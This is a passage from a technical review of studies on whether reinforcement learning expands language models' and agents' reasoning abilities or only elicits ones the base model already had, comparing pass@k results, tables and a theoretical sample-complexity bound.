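| 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
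| 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

Accuracy on the new problems nearly tripled, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell by 5.2 points, or about 43 problems. Most of that loss came late in training. The table shows results for GRPO, but three of the other five algorithms tested matched or slightly beat the base model on the new problems. So this experiment is better evidence that training added no new solutions than that it inevitably destroys old ones.

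To check whether correct answers were guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind them on the hardest school mathematics problems, those a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had answered 25 of these correctly, and for 24 of them it had reached the answer by valid reasoning at least once. On hard AIME problems, the figure was five out of six, excluding one unclear case. The pattern was the same in programming.

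They then listed which problems each model could solve at all. The base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that its starting model had not.

The perplexity test is less convincing. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens, and the trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model. But the test covered only two problems, and an average can hide a crucial step that the base model was very unlikely to produce. A single token with a probability of 0.001 raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token solution by less than 1%.

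Less random output explains part of the narrowing. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, but this only slightly reduced the gap between the two models. Adding a small KL penalty during training hardly changed pass@1 but lowered pass@128 a lot, which is surprising because the penalty should keep other answers possible.

Supervised training on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, did raise the curve at every number of attempts. This supports Li and Liu's point that the source of the training answers matters more than the name of the method.

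A smaller test in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026) agrees with Yue and colleagues. It used 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model answered incorrectly with greedy decoding but correctly after training. When sampled 64 times on each problem, the base model solved all 29 at least once, and it was right on 23.5% of single attempts. However, the paper reports that longer training produced a modest gain in reasoning, in addition to a much larger gain from better formatting.

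### Crossing curves in agents

Mathematics and code are common in pretraining data, so a base model might be unusually good at finding solutions there. Using software tools is a harder test of the elicitation view. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used three benchmarks for agents to compare 14 base models with their developers' post-trained versions. The models belong to two generations of Qwen (2.5 and 3.5), Google's Gemma 4 and Mistral's Ministral 3.

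Base models often fail at tasks that require tool calls because they get the format of the calls wrong. To reduce these errors, Oh and colleagues gave them a simple system prompt and used more forgiving rules for reading their calls. On one benchmark, these changes raised the share of tasks solved within 32 attempts from 15% to 49%, averaged across eight base models. The same changes made the post-trained models perform worse, so the researchers tested those models with each benchmark's usual setup.

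With 128 attempts, the base version of the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 solved over 85% of the tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop, while the post-trained version solved 56%. The next table shows where the difference came from.

| Result over 128 attempts | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Always succeeded | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Sometimes succeeded | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never succeeded | 12.4% | 44.0% |

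Post-training had moved tasks from middling success rates toward both extremes, much as in the ten-problem example. Model size also mattered. On WebShop, the curves for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma had not crossed by 128 attempts, while those for the 31-billion-parameter model crossed at about three. By Oh and colleagues' own measure, the base version gained more from retries in 36 of 42 comparisons.

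These comparisons cover everything the developers did after pretraining, so they can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The researchers also switched off the post-trained models' extended reasoning for the main tests, which may have hurt their performance. Midtraining may also have exposed recent base models to many records of agents at work, so the results show what the released base models could do, not necessarily what they had learned from ordinary web text.

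Oh and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Training a Qwen2.5 model with PPO raised its single-attempt score from 20.7% to 46.5% but lowered its score with 128 attempts from 76.6% to 55.0%. When they raised the sampling temperature during training for puzzles the model kept failing and lowered it for easy ones, the model scored 61.1% with one attempt and 69.7% with 128. Much of the drop with 128 attempts therefore came from how the training sampled its attempts.

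### Training for longer

Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would let a model reach answers its base version could not. ProRL, a 2025 method from NVIDIA, runs reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) compares a ProRL model with its starting model on graph colouring, which means colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour.

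On puzzles with 15 points, the ProRL model solved every one on the first attempt. The starting model solved 10% on the first attempt, 84% within 64 attempts and all of them within 512, so by the pass@k test this was elicitation. On puzzles with 20 points, the ProRL model solved 88% on the first attempt and 98% within two, while the starting model solved 0% in both cases. *The Invisible Leash* counts this as expansion.

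Accumulated mistakes don't seem to explain the starting model's drop to zero. If each extra point carried the same risk of error, a 10% success rate with 15 points would imply about 5% with 20. The larger puzzles may therefore need something the starting model lacked, though the rules are the same and it could already solve smaller ones. The comparison also found shrinkage on other tasks. ProRL started from a model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the result concerns what reinforcement learning adds to that model rather than to a purely pretrained one.

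*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) suggests that early training concentrates on answers that are already likely and can narrow the range of problems the model solves, while prolonged training explores more and can widen it. This would reconcile ProRL's results with those of Yue and colleagues, whose trained model was still losing coverage at 450 steps. The paper leaves for later work how far the widening can go and which base models allow it.

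### Agents that have to search in sequence

An agent can also collect information as it works. To answer "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?", it has to look up the director and then search for that person's nationality. An agent limited to one search per attempt can't get this from the documents, however many attempts it makes, because the second search depends on the result of the first.

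Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, therefore measured PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each may use up to T rounds of searching. They used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 200 questions, and trained another copy on worked solutions to the same questions. This table gives the number of problems out of 100 that each model solved at least once in 64 attempts. Where searching was possible, each attempt could use up to five rounds.

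| Type of problem | Starting model | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning | Gained / lost through reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 / 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 / 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 / 1 |

On questions where one search depends on the results of another, the starting model scored slightly higher than the model trained with reinforcement learning when each had one attempt (36.3% against 33.5%), but the trained model overtook it as the number of attempts grew. This is the reverse of the usual pattern. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training expanded what the agent could do.

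These counts are small. The mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, also had three gains and three losses, so some gains and losses happen by chance. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. Pooling both kinds of search question gives ten gains and two losses, which is harder to attribute to chance because a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time.

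On dependent searches, where the supervised model's performance fell, it tried about 15 different sequences of searches per question, compared with 40 for the starting model and 46 after reinforcement learning. Training on worked solutions narrowed the model's approach, whereas in Yue and colleagues' experiment, training on DeepSeek-R1's long solutions let a model solve a wider range of problems.

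Zhai and colleagues explain their result as reweighting, meaning that training shifted the agent towards strategies it already had. They say it improved how the agent used the information it found more than how it chose what to search for. This sounds like what Li and Liu call elicitation, in this case of very rare successes. The two papers could report the same measurements and still describe them differently, because they set different budgets for the number of attempts. Zhai and colleagues define expansion as solving a problem the starting model can't solve in any number of attempts, but they tested it with only 64.

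### Two attempts against sixteen

*KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect. Databricks trained GLM 4.5 Air, an open model, to search document collections. One version was trained to write reports from biomedical abstracts, and its average score rose from 66 to 85 over three rounds of training. On average, the better of two reports from the trained version scored higher than the best of sixteen from the starting model. The trained version scored higher at every number of attempts tested, which the Databricks researchers take as evidence that training did more than make the model produce its best work more reliably.

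Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the trained model can answer questions the base model never could. In the ten-problem example, the trained model solves no new problems and can no longer solve four that the base model could. Yet it also does better with two attempts (59%) than the base model does with sixteen (56%), and it leads at every number of attempts up to 17. The biomedical scores also count how many expected facts a report contains, so a higher best score needn't mean that the model answered a new question.

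A second KARL experiment tracked individual questions, each with a single right answer. The trained model solved 37.2% of the questions that the starting model had failed in all sixteen attempts, counting a question as solved if at least one of the trained model's own sixteen attempts was correct. None of these questions had been in its training data, so it had at least generalised. But sixteen failures in a row are fairly weak evidence that a model cannot answer a question, because they are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a success rate as high as 17% per attempt. If the starting model's true success rate on these questions was only 3%, it would have solved about 39% of them in another sixteen attempts without any training.

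Sampling the starting model again on the same questions, preferably several hundred times, would help show whether reinforcement learning reached answers that model could not. The KARL results still show a very useful improvement, because few users can run a search agent sixteen times and pick out the best report.

### Whether a complete solution ever turns up

The experiments differ in how often the starting model succeeded, and this decides how much training has to work with. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so it learns from a group only if some answers succeed and others fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, Oh and colleagues give the chance of such a mixed group of $n$ answers as

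$$J_n(p)=1-p^n-(1-p)^n$$

If the model has probability $p$ of answering a prompt correctly on each try, the chance that at least one of eight answers is correct is 34% when $p$ is 0.05 and 0.8% when $p$ is 0.001. When $p$ is zero, training on that prompt has no effect.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on whether the starting model ever produces a complete solution and whether it has the separate skills the solution needs. If both are true, training amplifies those solutions and skills. If the model has the skills but never combines them, it may first need examples of the combination. If it lacks the skills, it needs to learn those as well.

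To test this, Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. Each test problem used two to four operations, with at least one of each. Qu prepared the models differently, then gave them the same reinforcement learning. The table shows the share of 150 new problems solved within 64 attempts, before and after reinforcement learning.

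| Preparation | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | Gemma 3, 1 billion | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 50% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 18% → 48% | 63% → 99% | 7% → 32% |
| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 89% → 100% | 99% → 100% | 53% → 97% |

The two Qwen models carried out each operation almost perfectly but never combined them correctly, and they learned nothing from reinforcement learning. After only 100 examples that combined the operations, they sometimes succeeded, and reinforcement learning then raised their scores both with one attempt and with 64. Yue and colleagues did not find this kind of expansion in what a model could solve.

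Gemma seems to be an exception, since it went from 0% to 50% with no combined examples. Qu found in its training records that before reinforcement learning it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts each. That could be as few as six successes in 128,000 attempts. At that rate, the 9,600 attempts on the test problems would yield less than one success on average, so a score of zero is unsurprising. Under the 64-attempt test, training created Gemma's ability, but with enough attempts the same change would count as elicitation.

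The effect of the separate skills was less clear than that of complete solutions. Models that practised only the first operation and then saw 300 combined examples also improved a great deal, although they still failed almost every time at the second operation alone. Qu accepts that the experiments don't yet show that measuring separate skills improves the prediction.

*Select and Improve* (2026) found something similar with problem-solving strategies. Some models learned to solve artificial problems only forwards, others only backwards, and others both ways. The single-strategy models were about 80% accurate on problems with two to five steps. Reinforcement learning extended that accuracy to problems with six to nine steps, but progress then levelled off at about 60% for forward reasoning and 50% for backward. Models that knew both strategies did better because they learned which one suited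 each problem. They solved harder problems than before without inventing a new strategy during reinforcement learning.

Differences in how models are trained before reinforcement learning may also explain why results vary between model families. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has worked less well on Llama models than on Qwen models, and links this to studies that stress the importance of midtraining.

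### The base model barrier

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) shows mathematically that training needs more rewards when the starting model rarely succeeds. In the paper's simplified setting, an answer is a sequence of $N$ tokens, each chosen from $k$ possibilities. Exactly one sequence is correct and earns a reward of 1, while all others earn 0. If the starting model writes the correct sequence with probability $\alpha$, it needs about $1/\alpha$ attempts to produce it once, and the number of rewards needed for training also grows as $1/\alpha$.

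A model's average success rate hides its worst prompts, so they define a likelihood quantile:

$$Q(\varepsilon)=\sup\big\{\alpha:\Pr_x\big[q(y^*\mid x)\le\alpha\big]\le\varepsilon\big\}$$

where $q(y^*\mid x)$ is the starting model's probability of the correct answer to prompt $x$. If $Q(0.1)$ is 0.001, the model has at most a 0.1% chance on the hardest tenth of prompts. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of reward checks needed to bring the error rate down to $\varepsilon$ is about

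$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\min\left\{\frac{1}{Q(\varepsilon)},\,k^N\right\}+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

where $\gamma$ measures how clearly the features separate correct tokens from wrong ones. For prompts on which the model does no better than chance, the cost can reach $k^N$. With ten choices at each of 20 positions, that is 10²⁰. They prove that no algorithm that learns only from rewards for complete answers can do much better in the worst case. They call this the base model barrier.

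Rewarding each correct step reduces the term $k^N$ to roughly $Nk$, which is 200 in the example, because the model can learn one token before moving on to the next. This is the mathematical counterpart of Li and Liu's barrier-crossing. Rewarding steps requires a checker that can judge unfinished work, which is easy to write for Qu's digit strings but much harder for a proof.

The theory assumes that only the model's last layer is trained, and it doesn't account for the many correct solutions that real problems usually have. It also describes the worst case. In practice, success on easier problems can make harder ones reachable, as it did in *Select and Improve*. A check on a real model fits the theory but is not a very strong test of it. On MATH500, the post-trained Qwen3-8B had higher likelihood quantiles than its base version over most of the range, but both were at zero on the hardest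 problems.

### What would change each side's mind

Yue and colleagues treat the base model's score over many attempts as an approximate ceiling for the trained model. A trained model that stayed above this ceiling would refute their conclusion about current methods, provided its reasoning was valid and the base model had a suitable prompt. They don't claim that the limit is permanent, because they think larger-scale training, better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment might produce such a model.

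The case for expansion is also vulnerable, because the original model might catch up if given more attempts or a better prompt. The KARL researchers accept that if training only sharpens a model, its best result over many attempts should stay about the same. Their claim would therefore fail if GLM 4.5 Air matched the trained model after a few hundred attempts. Zhai and colleagues' result would likewise fail if more attempts let the original model solve the questions that only their trained agent had solved. A better prompt could also overturn such results, as the jump from 15% to 49% in Oh and colleagues' base models suggests.

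Both sides would still need to agree on how many attempts to allow, since a base model with unlimited attempts eventually solves everything. One reasonable limit is the number of answers sampled during training. In Yue and colleagues' controlled experiment, 450 steps with 128 prompts and eight answers each come to about 230 answers per training problem, close to the 256 attempts they allowed the base model. Sixteen attempts would be far too few by this standard. If a trained model regularly solved new problems that its starting model failed at even with as many attempts as training used, calling the ability elicited would be of very little use to a developer, who could not practically have obtained it by sampling the starting model.
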